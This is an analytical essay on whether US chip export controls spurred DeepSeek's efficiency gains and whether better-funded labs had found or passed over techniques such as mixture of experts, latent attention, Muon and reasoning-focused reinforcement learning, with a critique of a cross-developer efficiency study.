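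Scarcity is a plausible cause of DeepSeek's gains, but most of the evidence is that DeepSeek was efficient and the export controls existed. The commentary names no technique that DeepSeek developed because of a shortage. It also criticises the controls as easy to evade, through a black market in chips and through rented computers in other countries. If DeepSeek could easily evade the controls, it faced less scarcity.

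Liang's remarks are better evidence, since he knew what his company lacked. Heim and Huang quote him as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also said that an efficiency gap meant needing twice the computing power for the same result, and that a second gap, in data use, raised this to four times.

Heim and Huang read the factor of four as a shortage of compute, but the words they quote describe less efficient methods, which need four times as much compute to reach the same result. Chinese labs had fewer chips than their rivals, and if Liang was right, they were also still less efficient when he spoke, so the controls had not yet given them an advantage in efficiency.

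Liang had also said that money was never the problem, but by 2026 he was saying that DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models. A lab with a small budget has to economise even if it can buy any chip. Evidence that DeepSeek economised because it had little compute would therefore not show that the export controls were responsible.

### Reasons to doubt it

Amodei rejects the scarcity argument, saying that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American labs, that export controls were not the main reason it innovated, and that its engineers are very talented. He bases the first claim on the reported 50,000 chips. If DeepSeek had only its A100s and a few thousand H800s, the gap was far larger than he suggests. Amodei also wanted stricter controls, and his case for them would have been weaker if the existing ones had helped DeepSeek.

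Heim and Huang are more moderate. They call the compute gap DeepSeek's main constraint, but they argue that the controls had barely begun to widen it. Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions. The companies would feel the full effect of the controls only when they needed to replace or expand those data centres, for example if next-generation models took 100,000 chips to train.

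They also expect controls to affect inference more than individual training runs, because AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers. DeepSeek's slow public service, which SemiAnalysis read as a way to save chips for research, gives some support for this. Moonshot is a clearer case. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the compute to meet demand. Scarcity therefore explains DeepSeek's work on cheap inference more convincingly than its work on cheap pretraining.

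Heim and Huang also argue that a lab may need many chips to develop methods that use fewer, because engineers find efficient methods by trial and error, and each trial takes compute. They think DeepSeek's access to a large cluster, and to cloud providers that the export controls did not cover, was probably crucial. If so, its efficiency came partly from having plenty of compute.

DeepSeek's skills may also predate the shortage. In testimony for the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen traced some of its strategies to the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had experience with machine learning and with using its computers efficiently. If DeepSeek's engineering culture came from High-Flyer, export controls are not needed to explain it, though they may have made those skills more valuable.

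### When the techniques appeared

If scarcity produced V3's techniques, they should date from after the controls. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides dates for 17 innovations in V3's pretraining. Nine of them appeared before October 2022, including the transformer itself and an early study of 8-bit number formats. The other eight appeared after the US banned the H800:

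| Innovation | Published | Developer | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit training of large language models | October 2023 | Company in the US | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Pipeline schedule with little idle time | November 2023 | Company in Singapore | negligible |
| Many small experts | January 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | Company in the US and France | 3.9 × 10²³ |
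| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Tests of fill-in-the-middle training | June 2024 | DeepSeek | 8.6 × 10²² |
| Load balancing by bias | August 2024 | DeepSeek | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.7 × 10²³ |

(Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap using the text on both sides of it. Researchers in the US had published the method in July 2022.)

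The dates of DeepSeek's own innovations are weak evidence that scarcity caused them. All five came after the ban, but Liang founded the company in 2023, so everything it invented had to come after the first controls. The small experts are more informative, because DeepSeek published that design, with tests on models of up to 145 billion parameters, less than three months after the ban. It therefore probably began the work while it could still buy H800s. This technique also has the best evidence of a large saving.

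Three of the eight came from companies outside China, which the controls did not affect. Researchers evidently worked on 8-bit training, reducing idle time in pipelines and multi-token prediction even without a shortage of legal chips.

The H800's slow links explain even less of DeepSeek's gains. The two techniques aimed at them, avoiding tensor parallelism and tuning the routes between servers, make up for a handicap American labs did not have, so they are not gains those labs missed. Latent attention saves memory, but the H800 has as much memory as the H100. DeepSeek may have wanted these savings because it had few chips, but any lab on a tight budget would want them too.

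### How much compute it takes to find an improvement

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. He chose these models because both were among the best open-weight models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. He left out techniques that neither developer had adopted, even if the papers on them were widely cited.

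For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP for all the models trained in the experiments and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, about 80,000 times less than V3's pretraining.

He then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute or hardware. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. These estimates probably overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers could have designed smaller experiments or run their chips for longer.

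Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most do the same mathematics faster or divide it among more chips, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, developing one method of saving memory across many chips took the equivalent of about 350 H100s.

Excluding the nine, the FLOP used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those that take almost no FLOP, about 10²⁴ FLOP. That would still be 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025.

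Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware. His figures for DeepSeek's own innovations seem to support this. The five innovations together took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 2,048 H800s could perform in about nine days at V3's training speed.

But three of DeepSeek's innovations are among the five on the list that took the most compute. Four of those five took roughly 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times more than the original transformer. This fits Heim and Huang's suggestion that DeepSeek needed substantial compute to become efficient. A lab limited to eight H100s would have struggled to test the small experts at the scale DeepSeek did, although it might have found the idea with smaller models.

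The study's main weakness is that it counts only published experiments. Barnett says he may be missing a large amount of compute used for failures and early exploration, and this could completely change the findings for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek divided its compute as other labs do, its experiments and failed runs cost perhaps $20 million to $55 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would occupy 2,048 H800s for about 7 to 18 months, compared with 9 days for the published experiments. With that much to run, a shortage of chips could well have forced DeepSeek to choose its experiments more carefully.

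Barnett lists other gaps. He usually doesn't count the earlier research behind an idea, or later work confirming that the idea works in large models, which often uses much more compute than the original research. He has no data on the private innovations of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which work at the largest scale. He also leaves out reinforcement learning, and therefore everything new in R1. Because developers tend to cite their own colleagues, his list probably gives DeepSeek too large a share of V3's innovations.

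Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whether it saves 1 per cent of compute or 70 per cent. If most of the large gains came from the half of the innovations that took the most compute to develop, a cap could block that half and far more than half of the progress. He suggests measuring the size of each gain in future work.

Finally, his data come from a time when the leading labs had plenty of compute. He thinks a severe cap could push researchers towards experiments that need less compute and methods that suit small training runs. This is close to the Brookings argument, but he has no evidence on whether it happens. His study suggests that scarcity did not prevent DeepSeek's research, but it can't show whether scarcity inspired that research.

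### Did the controls change what Chinese researchers worked on?

Induced innovation is the idea in economics that when something becomes scarce or expensive, inventors put more effort into using less of it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this across Chinese AI by comparing China with the US before and after major American policy decisions.

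Their most precise result concerns forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it. Around the policy decisions, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models, running them efficiently, adapting them with fewer resources and using them on small devices.

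Both results fit induced innovation, but they do not establish that the controls caused the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and interest in language models then rose around the world. Comparing China with the US removes the effect of ChatGPT only if that effect was the same in both countries, which is doubtful because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The Chinese government was also encouraging open software, and many Chinese companies had less money to spend on compute. Jin and colleagues write only that the controls are "associated with" the changes.

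The results are also only loosely related to DeepSeek's work. Making a fork takes a few seconds and need not lead to anything new. The research topics mostly concern finished models, whereas V3's largest savings came from the design of the model DeepSeek pretrained. A stronger study would compare Chinese labs that had stocked up on chips before a ban with similar labs that had not, and measure which improved their methods faster. DeepSeek would fit the scarcity argument poorly in such a study, because it had one of the larger stocks.

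### A harder test in November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could make up for missing chips by renting them abroad. US law did not stop cloud companies from selling them compute (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The US Commerce Department changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

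The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

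The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). V3's cluster was nearly three times as large. A lab that rented just under the limit could still train a model like V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in about five months. It could repeat the published experiments behind DeepSeek's five innovations in under a month. The rule is a much greater obstacle to the models Chinese labs now want to build, which are several times larger.

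Moonshot responded by immediately abandoning a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company said that losing all access to overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

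If Moonshot is right, the strongest form of the scarcity argument is wrong, because tighter controls would slow a leading Chinese lab instead of speeding it up. A weaker form could hold, because Moonshot could respond to the shortage by finding better methods and still fall behind if those methods saved less compute than the rule took away.

Z.ai may already be an example. The Business Times reports that the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release and may not appear until 2027. It has about 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets this smaller model match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. But Z.ai must have developed most of that design before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have inspired it.

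It will be hard to isolate the rule's effect, because American labs were making distillation more difficult at the same time. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans partly blamed those safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers expected to fall nine months behind the best American models if they lost distillation completely, up from three to six months. A slowdown in 2027 could therefore come from either the rule or the limits on distillation. The most useful comparison would be a Chinese lab that kept its overseas chips but lost access to distillation.

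## Had better-funded labs found these gains, or passed them over?

Papers and releases from before DeepSeek's own publications show that rivals already had some of its main techniques.

| Technique | Evidence from other labs | DeepSeek's publication | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google papers from 2017; reports about GPT-4 in 2023 | January 2024 | Google had it and OpenAI probably did; Meta turned it down |
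| Many small experts | None in public | January 2024 | New, unless closed labs had it privately |
| 8-bit training | Inflection-2, November 2023 | December 2024 | Some rivals had it; DeepSeek's refinements may be new |
| Latent attention | Simpler relatives from 2019 | May 2024 | New, unless closed labs had it privately |
| Workarounds for the H800's slow links | None needed | December 2024 | Not worth adopting with faster links |
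| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | January 2025 | OpenAI had it and kept the method private |

The last column is least certain for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which publish little about how they train their models.

### Mixture of experts

Google researchers described a large mixture of experts in 2017, and by 2021 the company had trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a mixture of 16 experts, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. In February 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 used the design. Google therefore had the basic idea well before V3, and OpenAI probably did too.

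Better-funded labs had less to learn from DeepSeek than its largest multipliers suggest. Those multipliers, 2.5 to 5.5, are relative to dense models. Relative to GShard, Google's 2020 mixture-of-experts design, the multiplier was only about 1.35. A lab that already used a mixture of experts could expect a gain closer to 1.35 from switching to smaller experts, although DeepSeek did not measure the multiplier over GShard in larger models.

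Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, arrives at a similar figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that the basic mixture of experts gives about a twofold gain and raises this to threefold to allow for V3's refinements, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for the refinements. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he made the adjustment after a reader's comment, so his figure is only a loose check.

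Amodei concedes that part of this was new, crediting DeepSeek with pushing mixtures of experts further than before. He knew Anthropic's unpublished methods, and he had little reason to exaggerate, since he plays V3 down in most of his essay. But he doesn't say whether OpenAI or Google had privately gone as far.

### Eight-bit training and communication between chips

An American start-up used 8-bit numbers in a large training run before DeepSeek did. In November 2023, 13 months before V3, Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, partly with 8-bit numbers, using about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's compute. Another American company had published a method for training language models in 8 bits in October 2023.

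Inflection did not explain how it controlled rounding errors. DeepSeek's solution may have been new, or it may have been one of several developed privately for a problem that any lab training in 8 bits would face.

American labs' chips had faster links than the H800's, so these labs had little reason to avoid tensor parallelism or limit each token to experts on four servers. DeepSeek itself later dropped the four-server limit and redesigned how the work is divided among the chips, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes.

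DualPipe, which lets chips calculate while data is in transit, is harder to classify because it would help on H100s too. Byrnes counts such work among optimisations specific to one set of hardware and one training setup. Labs have to redo them whenever they buy faster chips or build bigger clusters, just to keep the same share of the chips busy. A closed lab with a large mixture-of-experts model must have had some way to keep its chips calculating during data transfers, but it need not have looked like DualPipe.

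### Latent attention

Byrnes traces latent attention to a method from 2019 in which all heads share one set of keys and values. This made long inputs practical but worsened the model's answers. Grouped-query attention, with several shared sets, recovered some of the lost quality, and latent attention recovered more. Other researchers had been studying the problem for five years, but nobody seems to have published DeepSeek's solution earlier. Amodei considers V3 particularly innovative in its handling of the key-value cache.

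DeepSeek published latent attention with V2 in May 2024, before V3 appeared. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had known for over a year that DeepSeek was probably the most capable lab in China. Anthropic therefore had reason to read the V2 paper, and a lab that serves many long conversations stood to gain from the method. If Anthropic had nothing comparable and ignored the method, it overlooked a gain, but it has not disclosed what kind of attention its models use.

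Meta's choice of attention design is public, but it is weak evidence that Meta passed over an easy improvement. Llama 3.1 405B, which used grouped-query attention, came out in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek-V2. Meta must have chosen the design and started training before it could have read DeepSeek's paper and tested the method.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the method. Shortly after R1's release, Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led OpenAI to o1. Amodei also says R1 essentially replicates o1.

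Chen had an interest in saying that OpenAI came first, but the release date of o1-preview supports him. He had less to gain from saying that DeepSeek worked independently. OpenAI, then, knew about the gain and kept it private. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also found that a model could learn to reason without any worked examples, as R1-Zero did. Chen referred only to "some of the core ideas", and Amodei's essay does not mention R1-Zero.

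Other rich labs may have overlooked this gain until OpenAI demonstrated it. R1-Zero's training cost about $202,000, so any of them could have afforded such a run in early 2024. Several had the strong base model it required, but they may have lacked a reason to believe that the method would work so well. Amodei says that Anthropic also found large gains from this kind of training, but he doesn't give a date, so we can't tell whether Anthropic found them before or after o1.

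### Private discoveries at closed labs

Amodei says that every frontier AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers, frequently small ones (about 1.2), sometimes medium ones (about 2), and occasionally very large ones (about 10). Four small gains and one medium one would compound to about 4. If he is right, the leading labs were accumulating savings as large as DeepSeek's without telling anyone, and the public noticed DeepSeek's mainly because DeepSeek published them.

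The claim is plausible, but Amodei names no example from Anthropic. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and DeepSeek looks less exceptional if such gains are routine. He writes that American and Chinese labs will soon apply any of DeepSeek's methods they haven't already discovered, which leaves open whether American labs already had them.

Byrnes suspects that some of these multipliers count the same progress twice. Suppose a lab uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the extra communication lowers the share to 40 per cent. If its engineers then get the share back to 60, the lab could record a multiplier of 1.5, although an outsider would see only a larger cluster running as efficiently as the old one. Some of DeepSeek's communication work is like this. Amodei's medium and large multipliers would be more informative if he had said which reduce the FLOP needed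 and which only keep the chips busy.

### Meta's choice of a dense model

Meta is the strongest candidate for a lab that passed over a gain, because it published both its choice and its reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. Managing complexity was one of its three priorities, along with data and scale. The paper cites Google's 2017 work on mixtures of experts, so Meta knew about the alternative. The question is whether Meta was right to reject it.

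On compute cost alone, the risk of a failed run probably didn't justify Meta's choice of a dense model. At $2 per chip-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $62 million. A mixture of experts of the same quality would have cost $25 million if it were 2.5 times as compute-efficient. If that run had failed completely and Meta had then trained the dense model, the total would have been $87 million. Trying the mixture of experts first would therefore have saved money on average unless its chance of complete failure was above 60 per cent. Meta could also have lowered the risk with smaller trial runs.

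The $37 million saving does not include the cost of delay. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 H100s, which cost about $23 million a month at the same price, so losing seven weeks on that cluster would cancel the whole saving. A late release could cost Meta more than the idle chips. The saving is also somewhat overstated, because mixtures of experts use chips less efficiently than dense models.

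Meta had less information when it chose a dense design for Llama 3 than we have now. It released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, so it must have chosen the design no later than early that year. DeepSeek published its small-expert design only in January 2024. Meta was choosing between a dense model and an older kind of mixture of experts, whose routers were known to be difficult to balance.

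Meta later defended its choice of a dense design by comparing Llama 3 with open-weight mixtures of experts. Llama 3 70B scored 83.6 per cent on MMLU and 68.0 per cent on MATH, while Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 76.9 and 54.1. Meta took such results as a sign that a dense design was not the limiting factor in a model's quality. Meta may be right, but the scores don't measure efficiency. Mixtral uses about 39 billion parameters for each token, little more than half as many as Llama 3 70B, and the two companies trained on different data.

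Meta's customers were another reason for a simple design. Many people run the smaller Llama models on their own hardware, where a mixture of experts is awkward because all its parameters have to fit in memory. This is a better reason to use a dense design for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters than for the 405B, which few people could run themselves. But Meta also used the 405B to improve the smaller models, so its timing affected them too.

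Meta reversed this decision within a year. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a mixture of experts with up to 128 experts per layer. Llama 4 came out just over three months after DeepSeek's V3, and V3's pretraining alone took almost two months, so Meta had probably begun the switch before it saw DeepSeek's results. The reversal shows that Meta no longer thought instability outweighed the savings. It does not prove that the earlier decision was wrong, because by then other labs had shown how to train such models reliably.

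Meta also chose fairly simple methods for Llama 3's later training, such as training on the best of several sampled answers. It avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta thus turned down techniques related to both of DeepSeek's most valuable ones for the same reason. Stability is a weaker argument against reinforcement learning, because a failed run of R1-Zero's size would have cost Meta very little. However, labs then used reinforcement learning mostly to match people's preferences, and OpenAI had not yet shown what the method could do with checkable answers.

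Meta probably passed over an efficiency gain of roughly a factor of two on its largest run because it misjudged the risk of a method it knew about, not because it failed to notice the method. Google chose to use the method at about the same time. Llama 3 is evidence that one rich lab can be too cautious, so Meta's use of 11.6 times V3's compute is a poor guide to how far the other leading labs were behind DeepSeek.

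### A mistake that several rich labs shared

Byrnes mentions an older error that is a better example of an overlooked gain. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that a lab with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model and comparatively little to train on more text. Labs followed this advice when they built the largest models of the next two years. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter was better. Its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed the lab's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same amount of compute.

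For two years, the best-funded labs wasted compute because they divided it badly between parameters and text. Byrnes argues that the correction took so long because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs at different sizes. A lab with little compute could hardly have found it first, and a rich lab did. Labs can evidently share a costly mistake for years, but discovering some of these mistakes may require a large budget.

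### Muon, an optimiser from outside the labs

A more recent gain, in optimisers, came from someone with hardly any compute. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, the corrections calculated from each batch of text, into changes to the parameters. Since well before GPT-3, most labs have used Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It adjusts each parameter separately, even though the parameters form matrices that work as a unit.

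Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024 during an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which grew out of code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. For a matrix of parameters W with gradient G, Muon does the following at each step:

1. It updates a running total of gradients: M = μM + G, with μ usually 0.95.
2. It splits M into directions and strengths, M = UΣVᵀ, and drops the strengths to get O = UVᵀ.
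3. It moves the parameters: W = W − ηO, where η is the step size.

Suppose M has three directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1. An update proportional to M would go almost entirely to the first. Muon weights all three equally, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

Splitting M exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result. It scales M down and applies the polynomial 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ to the strengths five times, using only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one application and 0.99 after two, after which it stays between about 0.7 and 1.2. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim that the method uses training data over 30 per cent more efficiently, so it needs at least 23 per cent less data for the same result, and adds under 3 per cent to the running time.

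Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The original version's advantage shrank with bigger models and more training text, because some parameters kept growing until they were too large for 16-bit numbers to store precisely. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. The entries of O also get smaller as the matrix gets larger, so they multiplied O by 0.2 × √(the matrix's longer side) to keep the steps about as large as AdamW's. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52 per cent of the training compute.

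Other researchers have had trouble reproducing a saving that large:

| Study | Size of models | Muon's compute multiplier over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2025 | up to 1.5 billion parameters | about 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, September 2025 | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, December 2025 | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 at every size |

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimiser carefully. They think many reported twofold gains come from comparing a new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the step size in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Muon's speedup over a well-tuned AdamW fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedups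 in tokens rather than time. Good implementations of such optimisers can take up to 10 per cent longer per step, so a 1.1-times speedup could disappear in practice.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, also attribute the decline to tuning, but of the new optimizers rather than the baseline. The best step size and weight decay change with the size of the model, and when they adjusted both correctly, the multiplier held at about 1.4. They add that studies easily disagree because prediction error falls so slowly with compute that a 2 per cent difference in error can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in estimated compute.

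Later tests on larger models favour Muon. In the Nvidia study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on as much as 3 trillion tokens. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. Their advantage was clearest when each step used up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports that a modified Muon matched AdamW's error with about half the compute in large mixture-of-experts models. These results suggest that the gain persists in large models, although neither directly tests how much compute the original Muon saves at the frontier.

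Muon is a better example of a cheap discovery than anything in V3. A contest run took 45 minutes or less on one machine with eight H100s and cost about $12 or less at $2 per chip-hour. Much of the idea was already in print. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, reduces to Muon's rule if it uses only the current gradient. A rich lab could have found Muon years earlier with a few weeks of experiments, so it meets the definition of an overlooked gain unless some lab already had it privately.

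Missed gains are easier to recognise in hindsight. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), describes the attempts to replace Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Wen and colleagues list ten published methods with claimed multipliers between 1.4 and 3. A lab that believed all of these claims would waste a lot of compute, and it can't tell from small experiments which gains will survive in a large model. Jordan himself distrusts papers about optimisers and relies on timed contests, according to a remark quoted by the blogger varunneal.

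Switching also takes engineering work. AdamW treats each number separately, so engineers can divide the numbers among chips however they like, but Muon needs a whole matrix in one place. On a run as expensive as Llama 3.1 405B's, a multiplier of 1.1 would save about $6 million and one of 1.4 about $18 million. The larger saving would easily pay for the work, but the smaller one might not justify the risk to a flagship model.

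Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They found that with enough pretraining text, a model trained with AdamW does better than one trained with Muon after both are fine-tuned for particular tasks. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Leading labs pretrain on a lot of text and always train their models further, so a lab that stayed with AdamW could have made the better choice without knowing why it was better.

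Chinese labs adopted Muon openly. Moonshot used a version of it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to the open-source AI software project PyTorch. DeepSeek adopted it in V4 for faster learning and more stable training, and credited both Jordan's group and Moonshot. This adoption came over a year after Moonshot's paper because DeepSeek's releases in between built on V3 instead of starting again. OpenAI employs Jordan, which suggests it noticed his work, but it has not said which optimiser it uses.

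### A comparison of 809 models

Individual cases can't show how much efficiency differs across the industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those use while answering. For each model, they estimated

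log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The score is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures a company's usual advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model.

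An effect corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(effect/0.789). DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, so its multiplier is about 2.3, meaning that on average it got as much out of its compute as a small developer would have got out of 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's multiplier is 60.5. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published effects with the same formula. The right-hand column uses a separate estimate for 61 models that the major developers trained with above-average compute, and compares each company with DeepSeek.

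| Developer | All models, compared with small developers | Large models, compared with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | not available |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 13 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 0.2 |
| Google | 6 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 |

DeepSeek ranks last in efficiency among the ten major developers in the first column, but its estimate is too imprecise to establish that ranking. DeepSeek's effect is not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8. Among large models, DeepSeek is estimated to be about seven times as efficient as Meta but less efficient than OpenAI and Anthropic, as we would expect if Amodei is right about private discoveries.

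But the study's compute figure for V3 is 18 times too high. The paper's appendix gives it as 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the formula 6 × N × D yields with N set to all 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With the right figure, V3 would look 18 times as efficient, and DeepSeek's average would also rise, but by less because it covers several models. We therefore can't tell from the study whether DeepSeek was more or less efficient than its rivals.

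The figures for closed labs are also doubtful, because Mertens and colleagues had to take them from a website that estimates the size of unpublished models. They put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. At V3's speed and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would have cost about $6.5 billion, more than the $5 billion that OpenAI is thought to have spent on all its research and development compute in 2024.

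These errors affect the study's main conclusion, that compute rather than better methods drives the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. When they repeat the analysis without the website's estimates, the best model is V3, whose compute figure is inflated. They attribute 1.5 of V3's log-odds gain over Llama 2 70B to extra compute. V3 actually used about four times as much compute, which would account for only about 0.5 at 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute. A new estimate with corrected data would change the other numbers too, but it would probably attribute much more of the gain to better methods.

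The results for shared progress and for smaller models depend less on a few disputed figures. Between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024), shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent needed 50 times less compute than the first one to do so. Company effects explain 14 to 34 per cent of the differences in performance, depending on the group of models, so some developers seem to have methods or data that others lack.

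### Does the spread within companies mean waste?

The study's most surprising result is how much efficiency varies among models from the same company. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues ranked the major developers' models by how much better or worse they did than expected. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. They suggest this variation could mean that designs can still become much more efficient. If so, rich labs may be wasting most of the compute they use for many of their models.

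A factor of 41 is less dramatic when converted back into test scores. It corresponds to 1.27 log-odds, or the difference between 35 and 65 per cent for two models that should each have scored 50. That gap is still large, but choices that have little to do with wasted compute can produce it.

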